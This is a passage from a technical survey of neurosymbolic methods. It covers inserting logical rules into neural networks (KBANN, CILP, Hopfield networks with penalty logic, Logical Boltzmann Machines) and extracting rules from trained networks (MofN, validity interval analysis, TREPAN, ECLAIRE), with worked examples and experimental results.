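Towell and Shavlik's statement that the network responds exactly as its rules do before training is true of step neurons, but the last column shows that sigmoids with ω = 4 lose some of the signal at each level. If a further rule required A and another conclusion that also had an output of 0.64, the sum would be only 5.1, below the threshold of 6, and the network would wrongly output no.

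Doubling ω to 8 removes this error and raises A's output to 0.98. However, larger weights push the neurons onto the flat ends of the sigmoid, where training changes the weights only slowly. Towell and Shavlik had this problem even with ω = 4, because their networks' initial outputs were close to 0 or 1, and the standard measure of error hardly corrects such outputs even when they are wrong. They replaced it with cross-entropy, which treats outputs as probabilities and penalises these mistakes much more heavily.

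The rules determine only some of the links. KBANN adds input neurons for facts that the rules don't mention but an expert considers relevant, and extra hidden neurons if the user asks for them. It then adds a link with weight zero between every pair of neurons in neighbouring levels that isn't yet linked, and finally adds a tiny random number to every weight and threshold. These additions don't noticeably change the network's answers at first, but they let it learn to use a condition that a rule wrongly omits, because training can strengthen a weak link but can't create a missing one. Without the random numbers, the extra hidden neurons would start out identical, receive identical corrections and stay identical.

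Towell and Shavlik tested the effect of missing links in an experiment on promoters, short DNA sequences that precede genes. They took ordinary networks with one hidden layer and linked them only to the inputs that their promoter rules mention. These networks made more errors than fully connected ones. Adding a random 5 per cent of the missing links was enough to make them more accurate than the fully connected networks. They did best with 15 per cent added, although KBANN's own networks did better still.

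### CILP: applying the rules until nothing changes

A logic program is a list of rules, each with one conclusion. A rule without conditions is a fact. The rule-application operator, written T_P for a program P, carries out one round of reasoning. It takes a truth assignment and returns a new one, in which a conclusion is true if the old assignment satisfies all the conditions of at least one rule for it. Everything else becomes false, even if it was true before.

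CILP (Connectionist Inductive Logic Programming), a 1999 system, builds a network that computes this operator. Each rule has a hidden neuron that computes the AND of its conditions, and each output neuron computes the OR of the rules for one conclusion. Each output then feeds back into the input of the same name to start the next round.

D'Avila Garcez and Odense use the example program "C if A; C if B; A", where the last item is a fact. They draw a compact network in which the two rules for C share a hidden neuron. The following network instead has one hidden neuron per rule.

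| Neuron | Incoming weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| h₁, for "C if A" | 1 from input A | 0.5 |
| h₂, for "C if B" | 1 from input B | 0.5 |
| h₃, for the fact A | none | −0.5 |
| Output A | 1 from h₃ | 0.5 |
| Output B | none | 0.5 |
| Output C | 1 from h₁ and 1 from h₂ | 0.5 |

A neuron without incoming links always has a sum of 0, so h₃ is always active and output B never is. Starting with everything false, the network runs like this:

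| Round | Inputs A, B, C | Active hidden neurons | Outputs A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | h₃ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | h₁, h₃ | 1, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1 | h₁, h₃ | 1, 0, 1 |

The third round changes nothing, so the network has reached a stable state in which A and C are true and B is false. All eight starting states lead to this one. For example, if the network starts with only B true, the first round makes A true because it is a fact, C true because of B, and B false because no rule supports it. In the second round, C stays true because of A.

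Some programs never settle. *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) gives the example "P if not P", which makes P true when it is false and false when it is true, so the network alternates forever. A program without negated conditions must settle if it starts with everything false, because each round can only add truths and there are finitely many to add. It may not settle from other starting points. For example, with the rules "P if Q" and "Q if P", a network that starts with only P true switches to only Q true, then back again.

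If the rules contain no cycle, the network always settles, even with negated conditions. The first round fixes the values that depend on no others, the next round fixes those that depend only on the first, and so on, level by level. KBANN computes the same result in one pass by giving each level its own layer. CILP reuses one hidden layer for every level, so it can also represent programs with cycles. According to d'Avila Garcez and Odense, earlier networks of this type were used to run logic programs in parallel, and CILP made them trainable by using smooth output functions.

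### Hopfield networks and the cost of breaking a rule

A Hopfield network, named after the physicist John Hopfield, has no layers. Any two neurons can share a link, which has the same weight in both directions. The neurons have step outputs and update one at a time. Every state of the network has an energy:

E = (sum of Tᵢxᵢ over all neurons) − (sum of wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all linked pairs)

Here xᵢ is 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if not, Tᵢ is its threshold, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between neurons i and j. Switching a neuron on changes the energy by its threshold minus the weighted sum of its inputs. This change is negative exactly when the sum exceeds the threshold, so an update never raises the energy. The network eventually stops in a state where switching any single neuron would not lower the energy.

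Pinkas (1991), in *Propositional Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Inconsistency in Symmetric Neural Networks*, connected this process to logic by introducing penalty logic. In penalty logic, each formula has a positive cost, and a truth assignment pays the costs of all the formulas it violates. The preferred assignments are those with the lowest total. This gives an answer even when the formulas contradict one another, as in an example from Odense:

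| True conditions | "A and B", cost 10 | "Not A or not B", cost 5 | "B", cost 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| A | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A and B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

No assignment satisfies all three formulas, so ordinary logic yields no useful conclusion from them. Penalty logic still has a preferred assignment, in which both A and B are true.

To write a formula into a Hopfield network, one turns its penalty into energy. "A implies B" fails only when A is true and B is false. The expression A(1 − B) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other three, so a cost of w gives the energy

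wA(1 − B) = wA − wAB

Comparing this with the general energy formula shows that A needs a threshold of w, B a threshold of 0, and the link between them a weight of w. Fixing one neuron shows what the network can infer about the other.

| Fixed neuron | Sum at the other neuron | Its threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | w | 0 | B becomes active |
| B inactive | 0 | w | A becomes inactive |
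| A inactive | 0 | 0 | Nothing: both values of B have equal energy |
| B active | w | w | Nothing: both values of A have equal energy |

The network therefore reasons in both directions. Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, contrast this with the if-then rules of systems such as KBANN and CILP. In those systems, "B if A" makes B false when A is false and no other rule supports B, whereas the implication "A implies B" leaves B's truth value open.

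The energies of several formulas simply add up. Take "A" with cost 1 and "A implies B" with cost 2. The only assignment with penalty 0 makes both true, so B follows. Now add "not A" with cost 3. The lowest penalty is now 1, for the two assignments in which A is false, and B can be either true or false. The new formula has removed an earlier conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary propositional logic. (Odense, whose example this is, also counts "both true" among the preferred assignments, but its penalty is 3.)

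Penalties can also express preferences between acceptable answers. In *Constructing Proofs in Symmetric Networks*, Pinkas designed networks whose lowest-energy states represent proofs of a given statement. The constraints for a valid proof are binding, while small extra penalties can favour shorter or more reliable proofs. The number of links grows with the cube of the maximum proof length.

The translation also works in reverse, from weights to formulas. A link of positive weight w between A and B has the same effect as the formula "A and B" with penalty w, and a link of weight −w has the same effect as "not both A and B" with penalty w. A positive threshold T on A corresponds to "not A" with penalty T, and a threshold of −T to "A" with penalty T. The resulting energies differ from the network's only by a constant, so the same states have the lowest energy. Pinkas (1991), in *Representation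 and Learning of Propositional Knowledge in Symmetric Connectionist Networks*, proved the equivalence and gave efficient algorithms for both directions.

A Hopfield network therefore always has a short description in penalty logic, with at most one formula per link and one per neuron, but this description may differ from the formulas used to build the network. The three contradictory formulas above have the energy 12 − 5AB − 2B. Translating this energy back into formulas gives "A and B" with penalty 5 and "B" with penalty 2, which don't conflict. The network preserves the order of preference among truth assignments, and many sets of formulas share the same order. A short description also doesn't make the preferred assignments easy to find, since a network with 50 neurons has 2⁵⁰ states to compare.

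### Why "A and B imply C" needs a hidden neuron

The rule "A and B imply C" fails only when A and B are true and C is false. With cost w, its energy is

wAB(1 − C) = wAB − wABC

The term ABC involves three neurons, whereas a link joins only two, and no choice of links and thresholds on A, B and C alone can replace it. The eight truth assignments split into two groups of four, those with an even number of true conditions and those with an odd number. Each condition is true in two members of each group, and each pair of conditions is true together in one member of each. With only thresholds and pairwise links, the energies of the two groups must therefore have the same sum. But the rule requires seven assignments to share the lowest energy and the eighth, with only A and B true, to have a higher one, which would make the even group's sum larger.

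A hidden neuron h solves the problem. One can replace −wABC with

−wh(A + B + C − 2)

and let h take whichever value gives the lower energy. If all three conditions are true, the bracket equals 1, so h becomes active and the energy falls by w. If two are true, the bracket is 0 and h makes no difference. If fewer are true, activating h would raise the energy, so h stays inactive. The result equals −wABC in every case. In the network, h has weight w to each of A, B and C and threshold 2w, while A and B share a link of weight −w. Pinkas, in *Symmetric Neural Networks and Propositional Logic Satisfiability*, showed that hidden neurons can replace links among three or more neurons in general.

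The lowest-energy states are now correct, but the network may fail to reach them. Suppose A and B are fixed as true, and C and h start inactive. C receives a sum of 0, which doesn't exceed its threshold of 0, and h receives 2w, which doesn't exceed its threshold of 2w. Neither switches on, so the network stays in the one state that violates the rule. To lower the energy, it would have to activate C first, which doesn't lower the energy by itself, and then h.

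### Logical Boltzmann Machines

A Boltzmann machine avoids getting stuck this way by making the updates random. A neuron becomes active with a probability given by the sigmoid of its sum minus its threshold, so an update occasionally raises the energy. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, the neurons form a visible group and a hidden group, with links only between the groups. In Logical Boltzmann Machines, Tran and colleagues write formulas into networks of this kind.

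They first rewrite the formula as a DNF in which no two ANDs can be true together. "A and B imply C" becomes

(not A) OR (A and not B) OR (A and B and C)

Each AND gets a hidden neuron with weight 1 on plain literals, −1 on negated ones, and a threshold of P − ε, where P is again the number of plain literals and ε lies between 0 and 1. Setting ε = 0.5 gives KBANN's values for ω = 1, and the thresholds in this example are then −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. When an AND is true, its hidden neuron can lower the energy by 0.5. Only one AND can be true at a time, so each of the seven satisfying assignments has a lowest energy of −0.5, while the violating assignment has a lowest energy of 0. If two ANDs could be true together, some satisfying assignments would have lower energy than others for no logical reason.

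To reason with the network, one fixes the known conditions and lets the other neurons update repeatedly. *Logical Boltzmann Machines* (2021), an earlier account of the method, describes this as a random movement towards assignments that satisfy the formula. In the situation that trapped the Hopfield network, with A and B fixed as true and C initially false, the third hidden neuron has a sum of 2, below its threshold of 2.5, but still becomes active with probability 0.38. If it does, it activates C with probability 0.73.

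Tran and colleagues tested the search on formulas that require 20 conditions to be true together with at least one of 10 others. There are about a billion possible truth assignments, and 1,023 of them satisfy the formula. The network found all 1,023 after about 7.5 million samples, less than one per cent of the number of possible assignments. However, a person can solve this formula at a glance. In a preliminary comparison, the method handled up to about 100 variables, well below what conventional logic solvers can handle.

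Tran and colleagues present the method as an advance on penalty logic, but the gain is mainly a simpler procedure, since both approaches use hidden neurons that don't appear in the original formula. Rewriting an arbitrary formula so that its ANDs exclude one another can take a great deal of computation. A formula that is already an AND of ORs is easier, because each OR can have its own hidden neurons and the energies add up. *Solving MaxSAT with Matrix Multiplication* (2023) uses a similar construction to search for assignments that satisfy as many ORs as possible. Each satisfied OR lowers a related quantity, the free energy, by the same amount.

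### What training does to the rules

All these constructions describe a network before training. D'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that training is not guaranteed to preserve the rules. The training procedure does not distinguish the weights that encode a rule from the other weights.

A small change in the threshold alone can change the rule a KBANN neuron encodes. If training lowers the threshold of the neuron for "A if B and C and D and not E" from 10 to just below 8 and leaves the weights unchanged, any three of the four conditions are enough to activate it. The neuron then encodes "at least 3 of 4" instead of AND.

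Something similar happened in the promoter networks. The original rules required every listed DNA letter to match, and they recognised none of the 53 promoters among the 106 examples. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik found that the rules they extracted after training accepted imperfect matches and ignored a large part of the original rule set. EITHER, a program that revises symbolic rules directly, dropped the same rules, which suggests that the data didn't support them. Keeping the original rules intact here would have defeated the purpose of training.

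The inserted weights still had an effect after training. When Towell and Shavlik kept the layout of their KBANN networks but replaced the weights and thresholds from the rules with small random ones, the trained networks made more errors. They also damaged the rules before inserting them. KBANN still did better than an ordinary network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two original ones, but not when they reversed 30 per cent of the conditions.

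Training can also change what a hidden neuron stands for. If the neuron for an intermediate conclusion starts responding to something else, every rule that uses that neuron's name becomes misleading, even if the rule's own weights stay the same. Towell and Shavlik reported in 1993 that the meanings of neurons in their networks were usually quite stable, but cited earlier work by Sutton suggesting that this may not hold in general.

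One remedy is to penalise changes to the original weights. Towell and Shavlik describe a penalty that, for a weight that has moved by d, is proportional to

d² / (1 + d²)

The penalty is 0.5 for a change of 1, 0.94 for a change of 4 and 0.98 for a change of 8. Because it levels off, it favours a few large changes over many moderate ones, so most of the original rules can stay readable while training overwrites a few completely. The penalty discourages change but does not prevent it, and the experiments in the 1994 paper did not use it.

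Another approach leaves the initial weights alone and adds the rules to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For "A implies B", suppose the network's outputs a and b are independent probabilities that A and B are true. The probability of a violation is then a(1 − b). This is the same expression as the Hopfield energy with w = 1, but here it guides changes to the weights instead of the neurons' states. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, it is 0.72, and training can reduce it by lowering a or raising b. D'Avila Garcez and Odense note that adding the rule to the loss prevents it from fading during training, since the network keeps learning it alongside the data, and allows a compromise where the rule and data conflict. The trained network may still break the rule on some inputs, or satisfy it in an unintended way, such as by hardly ever predicting A. Because no particular neuron or weight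 holds the rule, there is also no obvious place in the network to check for it.

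## Extracting rules from trained networks with hidden layers

In a network with hidden layers, the rule for an output neuron refers to hidden neurons, so a reader also needs a rule for each of those. Suppose that extraction from the individual neurons has produced three rules:

- yes if h₁ and h₂
- h₁ if at least 2 of {A, B, C}
- h₂ if D or not-E

These rules already form a complete description, with h₁ and h₂ as intermediate conclusions. Replacing h₁ and h₂ with their conditions gives a formula in the inputs alone. In DNF, this formula has six conjunctions, because each of the three ways to satisfy h₁ can be combined with either of the two ways to satisfy h₂.

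Errors also pass along the chain. If the search missed one of the rules for h₁, the extracted rules sometimes make h₁ false when the neuron is active. Later rules that require h₁ then fail to apply, and those that require "not h₁" apply when they shouldn't.

### What chaining takes for granted

Before chaining a trained network's rules, Towell and Shavlik assume that every hidden neuron's output is close to 0 or 1. They consider this a mild requirement because a steeper sigmoid can enforce it. They also assume that training hasn't significantly changed what the hidden neurons stand for, so each can keep its name from the original rules.

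Neuron outputs in the middle of the range can make the chained rules give wrong answers. If a neuron's meaning changes during training, its name becomes misleading but the rules' answers are unaffected, so measuring fidelity cannot reveal the change. Detecting it requires comparing the rule extracted for the neuron with the rule the neuron started from.

Towell and Shavlik expect the meanings of neurons to change greatly when the original rules lack a concept that the task requires, because training then adapts existing neurons to represent it. Extra hidden neurons can represent the missing concept instead, but they start without names. Saito and Nakano, who had no existing rules from which to name hidden neurons, wrote rules that led directly from inputs to outputs.

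### Tests on DNA sequences

The 1993 study tested MofN and SUBSET on two tasks from molecular biology, using networks that KBANN had built from published biological knowledge. In the promoter task, the network must distinguish 53 promoters from 53 other DNA sequences. It has four input neurons for each of the 57 positions in a sequence, one per DNA letter (A, C, G and T), for a total of 228 inputs. The starting rules require a promoter to have two regions where a protein binds to the DNA (minus-35 and minus-10) and a suitable twist of the DNA (its conformation).

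Splice junctions are the boundaries between the stretches of DNA that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and those it cuts out. The network must classify the middle of a 60-letter sequence as the start of a cut-out stretch, the end of one, or neither. Towell and Shavlik used a random sample of 1,000 of the 3,190 available examples to save computing time. The 21 starting rules, taken from biology textbooks, recognised 40 per cent of one kind of boundary and only 3 per cent of the other.

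The researchers repeated tenfold cross-validation ten times, each time dividing the examples into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. On promoters, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate on new sequences than the SUBSET rules and three symbolic learning programs, and about as accurate as the networks. On splice junctions, MofN, the networks and the two symbolic programs that could handle the task did not differ significantly in accuracy, while SUBSET was much less accurate.

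Fidelity, which Towell and Shavlik measured on the training examples, also favoured MofN.

| Task and method | Overall fidelity | Agreement where the network was right | Agreement where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |

(The top row can't be quite right, since an average of 98 and 10 per cent cannot be 99 per cent.)

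The last column matters most for understanding the network's mistakes. The promoter task has only two answers, so when the network is wrong, rules that disagree with it are right. The MofN rules gave the right answer for about nine in ten of the training sequences that the network got wrong, so they don't explain those errors. Training is meant to remove errors on these sequences, so the percentages in this column are probably based on few cases.

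SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN's rule sets had fewer rules than the original biological rule sets and about as many conditions. However, Towell and Shavlik counted MofN's rules and conditions before the final simplification step, which can split one rule into several.

To see what the rules looked like, they trained one network on all 106 promoter examples. MofN turned its roughly 3,000 links into nine rules. The top-level rule is "promoter if minus-10 and minus-35", without the conformation condition. One of the rules for the minus-35 region, with positions counted back from the start of the gene, is

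minus-35 if at least 3 of {C at −37, T at −35, G at −34, A at −33, C at −32}

The closest starting rule requires C, T, T, G, A and C at positions −37 to −32. The extracted rule ignores the T at −36 and tolerates two mismatches among the other five letters. Some rules are less clear. Five of the eight rules for the two regions still contain numerical weights, and Towell and Shavlik themselves call the set "somewhat murky".

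### Why rules can beat the network

On splice junctions, the MofN rules made slightly fewer errors on new sequences than the networks they came from. Towell and Shavlik had seen the same result on promoters in earlier tests. They attribute it to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental patterns in its training examples along with the real ones. MofN removes many weak links, which also removes some of the accidental patterns.

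They give three pieces of evidence. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting on promoters, the networks improved and the rules stayed about as accurate, so the rules' advantage disappeared. The gap between accuracy on training examples and on new ones was also smaller for the rules than for the networks. Finally, other researchers had improved networks' accuracy on new examples by deleting weak links without extracting rules.

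The MONKS problems, a set of artificial tests, allowed a more controlled experiment because the correct rules are known. They involve 432 imaginary figures with six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. In one problem, a figure counts as a "monk" if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. In another, it must have exactly two of six listed properties. Expressing this second definition in DNF takes 15 rules of six conditions each, but with M-of-N expressions it takes only one, namely "at least 2, and not at least 3".

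Towell and Shavlik damaged the correct rules, for example by deleting conditions or adding irrelevant ones, and built networks from the damaged rules. They then enlarged the training set until the network, the MofN rules and the SUBSET rules each classified all 432 figures correctly. The networks could learn their training examples under 13 kinds of damage, and in 12 of these MofN needed fewer examples than the network. Whenever the MofN rules were correct but the network still made errors, all of its errors were on figures outside its training set, as one would expect from overfitting. SUBSET, which doesn't deliberately discard weak links, usually needed more examples than either. Under one kind of damage it never found the correct rules, although the network reliably learned the task from half of the figures.

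Seven other kinds of damage to the rules for the second problem left the networks unable to learn even their training examples. Replacing one necessary condition with an irrelevant one was enough to cause this failure. An ordinary network with random initial weights learned the same problem from 47 per cent of the figures, so starting with a nearly correct set of rules can be worse than starting with no rules.

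### Validity interval analysis

Most networks don't start from a set of rules, as MofN's do, and many have distributed representations, in which a meaningful property corresponds to a pattern across several hidden neurons and no single neuron has a useful name. The computer scientist Sebastian Thrun designed validity interval analysis for such networks. Instead of translating each neuron, the method in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* tests a proposed rule on the network as a whole:

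1. Give every neuron an interval of possible outputs. The rule's conditions determine the intervals of the inputs, and the output neuron gets the interval for the opposite of the rule's conclusion. All other neurons start with the full range from 0 to 1.
2. Work forwards. For each neuron, calculate the lowest and highest weighted sums that the previous layer's intervals allow, and narrow the neuron's own interval accordingly.
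3. Work backwards. Use the intervals of later neurons to exclude values of earlier ones.
4. Repeat until an interval becomes empty or nothing changes.

An empty interval proves the rule, because it means no input can satisfy the rule's conditions and still produce the opposite answer. If the intervals stop changing and none is empty, the rule remains unproved.

The calculations use linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. This method can handle the nonlinear sigmoid because the sigmoid always rises, so each interval for a neuron's output corresponds to exactly one interval for its weighted sum.

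Suppose a neuron has weight 4 on each of A and B and threshold 6, and its inputs can have any value from 0 to 1. The rule "if A is at most 0.4, then no" can be proved by contradiction. If A is at most 0.4 but the output is at least 0.5, the sum 4A + 4B must be at least 6, so B must be at least 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. B cannot exceed 1, so the rule holds. For "if A is at most 0.6, then no", the same steps only narrow A to 0.5–0.6 and B to 0.9–1, which is not a contradiction. This rule is in fact false, since A = 0.6 and B = 1 give a sum of 6.4.

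A true rule can also remain unproved, because the method analyses one layer of weights at a time. For example, a network might have three hidden neurons with nearly step-like outputs for "A and B", "A and not B" and "B and not A", and an output neuron that needs at least two of them to be active. No input can activate the output, since the three conditions exclude one another. But when the method assumes that the output is active, each hidden neuron could still be on or off, because the other two could supply the required sum. No interval narrows, so the method finds no contradiction. Checking the four combinations of A and B separately would prove that the output is never active, but would take four proofs.

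The method also needs rules to test. One search for them starts from a single training example, whose answer is certain, and widens the interval of each input in small steps as long as the proof succeeds. Another starts from the most general rules, such as "the answer is always yes", and splits any it cannot prove into more specific ones.

Thrun tried the widening search on a network with five hidden neurons. The network had learned from 8,192 examples to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of the arm's five joints. A position is safe if the tip stays above the table. Under one extracted rule, the arm is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third's is at most 27.3 degrees, whatever the other three angles are. This rule alone covers 17.1 per cent of all joint positions, but coverage grew slowly after the first few rules.

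| Number of rules | Share of joint positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

(The paper's text claims that 11 rules cover more than half on average, which doesn't fit these figures.)

The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, but each rule covers a box with straight sides, so the rules need ever smaller boxes near the boundary, and no finite number fills the space completely. Every rule is provably correct, but the whole set is far too long to read. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

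Work on proving rules has continued, although in 2025 Wurm, who studied how hard such checks are, knew of no earlier attempt to prove them. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, apply proof to rules about hidden neurons. Their tool records whether each neuron in a layer is on or off for each example, then trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from this pattern. In a network that reads handwritten digits, one resulting rule for the digit 2 specifies the states of 15 of the 32 neurons in a layer. On new images, the rule was right in 94.7 per cent of the cases where it applied, but it covered only 18.4 per cent of the cases it was meant to describe.

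A solver called Marabou then looks for a counterexample, but only within a box around the training examples that satisfy the rule. If it finds one or runs out of time, the tool shrinks the box, down to a single example if necessary. A successful proof can therefore cover a broad region or just one image whose answer the user already knew.

### TREPAN: learning from the network's answers

Behaviour-based methods extract rules without interpreting the hidden neurons. One of them is TREPAN, the decision-tree method that Craven and Shavlik present in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*. An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer examples to work with at each level of the tree, because each question divides the remaining ones. TREPAN generates new examples that fit the answers so far and uses the network to label them, so it always has at least 1,000 examples for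 choosing a question. It draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data and ignores how features vary together, so some generated examples may be combinations that never occur in practice.

Each question can be an M-of-N expression. To decide which branch to extend next, TREPAN calculates

(share of inputs that reach the branch) × (1 − fidelity on those inputs)

A branch that 30 per cent of inputs reach, with 90 per cent fidelity, scores 0.03, so it is expanded before a branch that 5 per cent reach, with 60 per cent fidelity, which scores 0.02 even though its answers are less reliable. Craven and Shavlik stopped after at most 15 questions to keep the trees readable.

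They measured fidelity on new examples, and compared the trees with C4.5, a program that learns trees directly from the data.

| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of C4.5's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
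| Votes in Congress | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

The promoter row isn't comparable with MofN's 99 per cent, because it comes from a larger and harder set of 468 sequences and from examples outside the training set. Since there are only two possible answers, the row's three figures imply that the tree agreed with the network on about 90 per cent of the cases the network got right, but on only about 40 per cent of those it got wrong. The tree and MofN are very different methods, but both reproduce a network's correct answers much better than its errors.

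TREPAN's trees were also small. On protein-coding DNA, they averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5.

The approach is still used. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (*From MLPs to Logic*, 2026) trained a decision tree to imitate a network that diagnoses breast cancer. The resulting 14 rules were 89 per cent accurate. Keeping only the four most influential raised this to 92 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the network. On a diabetes task, they reduced 31 rules to eight, which were 73 per cent accurate against the network's 77. They describe the tree as an approximation and define its fidelity to the network, but don't report a figure for it. The results therefore show that the short rule sets classify fairly well, but not how closely they follow the networks.

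### Layer by layer through a convolutional network

Most of the early experiments used networks with one hidden layer. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), Odense and d'Avila Garcez asked how well M-of-N rules describe each layer of a deeper network. In a convolutional network, which is commonly used for images, each neuron in the early layers responds to a small patch of the image, and neurons for different patches share the same weights.

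These neurons are not simply on or off, so the method first chooses a cut-off for the neuron under study, picking the value that tells most about the network's final answer. It then chooses a cut-off for each of the neuron's inputs in a similar way, which turns them all into yes-or-no conditions. It sorts the conditions by the size of their weights and tries every M-of-N rule on the N largest. Each rule receives a score, and the lowest score wins:

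L = E + βC

E is the share of test cases in which the rule and the neuron disagree. C measures the rule's complexity. The rule's DNF contains M × N! / (M! × (N − M)!) literals, and C is the logarithm of this number divided by the logarithm of the largest number possible with the available inputs, so it lies between 0 and 1. The user chooses β, which sets how much complexity counts against a rule.

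One example in the paper is a neuron that responds to a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in pictures of clothing. With 25 inputs, the longest DNF has about 67.6 million literals. The paper gives the errors for three rules, and we can calculate the scores from these errors.

| Rule | Literals in DNF | C | E | L if β = 0.01 | L if β = 0.1 | L if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 0.025 | **0.030** | 0.074 | 0.511 |
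| At least 3 of 4 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.044 | **0.057** | 0.181 |
| One condition | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.130 | 0.130 | **0.130** |

(The paper prints these errors with a percentage sign, but its accuracy figures elsewhere imply that they are fractions, so that 0.025 means 2.5 per cent.)

C depends on the length of the DNF, so "at least 13 of 25" gets the highest possible complexity, although a person can read it in a moment. The measure therefore makes majority-vote neurons look less explainable than they are.

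Odense and d'Avila Garcez then compared three networks for recognising handwritten digits. All have two convolutional layers, a third layer of 128 neurons and an output layer. One uses the ReLU in its convolutional layers, and another uses tanh, an S-shaped function like the sigmoid that runs from −1 to 1. In both, the third layer was the hardest to describe because its neurons have many inputs whose small effects add up to a considerable one, as with the forty small weights in the single-neuron example. The output layer was the easiest, with an average error of about 1.3 per cent at a complexity of 0.087. In the first three layers, the tanh network allowed simpler rules than the ReLU network with little loss of accuracy, perhaps because tanh levels off at both ends, leaving fewer inputs with a marginal effect.

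The pattern reversed in the third network, which learned to reproduce its input images before its output layer learned to name the digits. Its third layer was easier to describe with rules than the third layers of the other two networks, but no rule of any complexity described its output layer accurately. How easily a layer translates into rules therefore depends on its training as well as its position.

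A rule for an output layer can reach high accuracy by always answering no. If a condition such as "the digit is 7" holds for a tenth of the images, such a rule is right 90 per cent of the time. Odense and d'Avila Garcez report 98.7 per cent for digits, at a complexity of 0.06, which is a clear improvement.

The failures in the hidden layers might mean that the search missed better rules. On small networks, the researchers compared the search with CORELS, which searches much more thoroughly. The CORELS rules were at most about three percentage points more accurate at similar complexity. This suggests that the search wasn't the main problem on the small networks, but CORELS was too slow to check the larger ones.

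The figures for each layer also don't show how well the rules would explain the whole network. Odense and d'Avila Garcez gave each rule the network's own values as inputs so that errors from earlier layers couldn't accumulate, as they would if the rules were chained together. If a rule needs ten hidden conditions to be correct, and each is wrong in 5 per cent of cases independently of the others, all ten are correct only about 60 per cent of the time. The same hidden neuron can also have different cut-offs in different rules, so a chain would need either a separate rule for each cut-off or a single compromise cut-off.

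In a further test, output-layer rules that matched the network almost perfectly on ordinary images often disagreed with it on altered ones. The researchers took 1,000 images with small alterations designed to fool the network, all of which it misclassified. The rules classified 376 of them correctly, which is good in a classifier but means that they disagreed with the network on more than a third of these images.

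### Chaining rules through deeper networks

Later weight-based methods for deeper networks usually learn the rules between layers from recorded outputs rather than calculate them from the weights. DeepRED and its faster successor REM-D start with a decision tree that describes each of the network's answers in terms of the last hidden layer, then replace each condition in the resulting rules with rules about the previous layer. If a rule has three conditions and each can be replaced by four alternative rules, it becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and the number multiplies again at the next layer.

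*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, a method that avoids this. ECLAIRE treats the complete if-part of a hidden-layer rule as a single condition and learns rules that predict, directly from the network's inputs, when that condition holds. If this takes four rules, the original rule becomes four rules instead of 64. ECLAIRE repeats this separately for every hidden layer and combines all the resulting rules by vote. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the data.

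The researchers compared ECLAIRE with REM-D and with a method that learns rules only from the network's outputs. In the XOR task, the correct output depends on only two of the ten inputs.

| Task | ECLAIRE | REM-D | Behaviour-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with ten inputs | 91.4%, 87 rules | 88.2%, 3,337 rules | 53%, 1 rule |
| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 94.6%, 1,485 rules | 87.3%, 1,183 rules | 94.1%, 151 rules |
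| Recognising 26 letters | 55.7%, 1,219 rules | 4.0%, 13,144 rules | 60.3%, 468 rules |

The percentages are fidelities on new examples. Looking inside the network helps with XOR. A tree-learning program chooses one input at a time, and neither of the two relevant inputs predicts anything by itself, so the behaviour-based method learned to give the same answer every time. The hidden neurons have already combined the two inputs, so ECLAIRE can build rules from the combination. On the particle data, however, the behaviour-based method reached almost the same fidelity with a tenth of the rules, and on the letter data it reached higher fidelity with fewer rules. ECLAIRE's final rules also link inputs directly to answers, so they no longer show what happens between the layers.

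Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, keep the hidden neurons in the rules. Their system works backwards from the output like DeepRED, but leaves each hidden condition as an intermediate conclusion in a logic program. They demonstrate it on a small XOR network with two hidden layers. The extracted rules, with shorter names for the neurons and rounded numbers, are:

- the answer is 0 if k ≤ −0.372, and otherwise 1
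- k ≤ −0.372 if h ≤ 0.223
- k ≤ −0.372 if h > 0.746
- h ≤ 0.223 if both inputs are 0
- h > 0.746 if both inputs are 1

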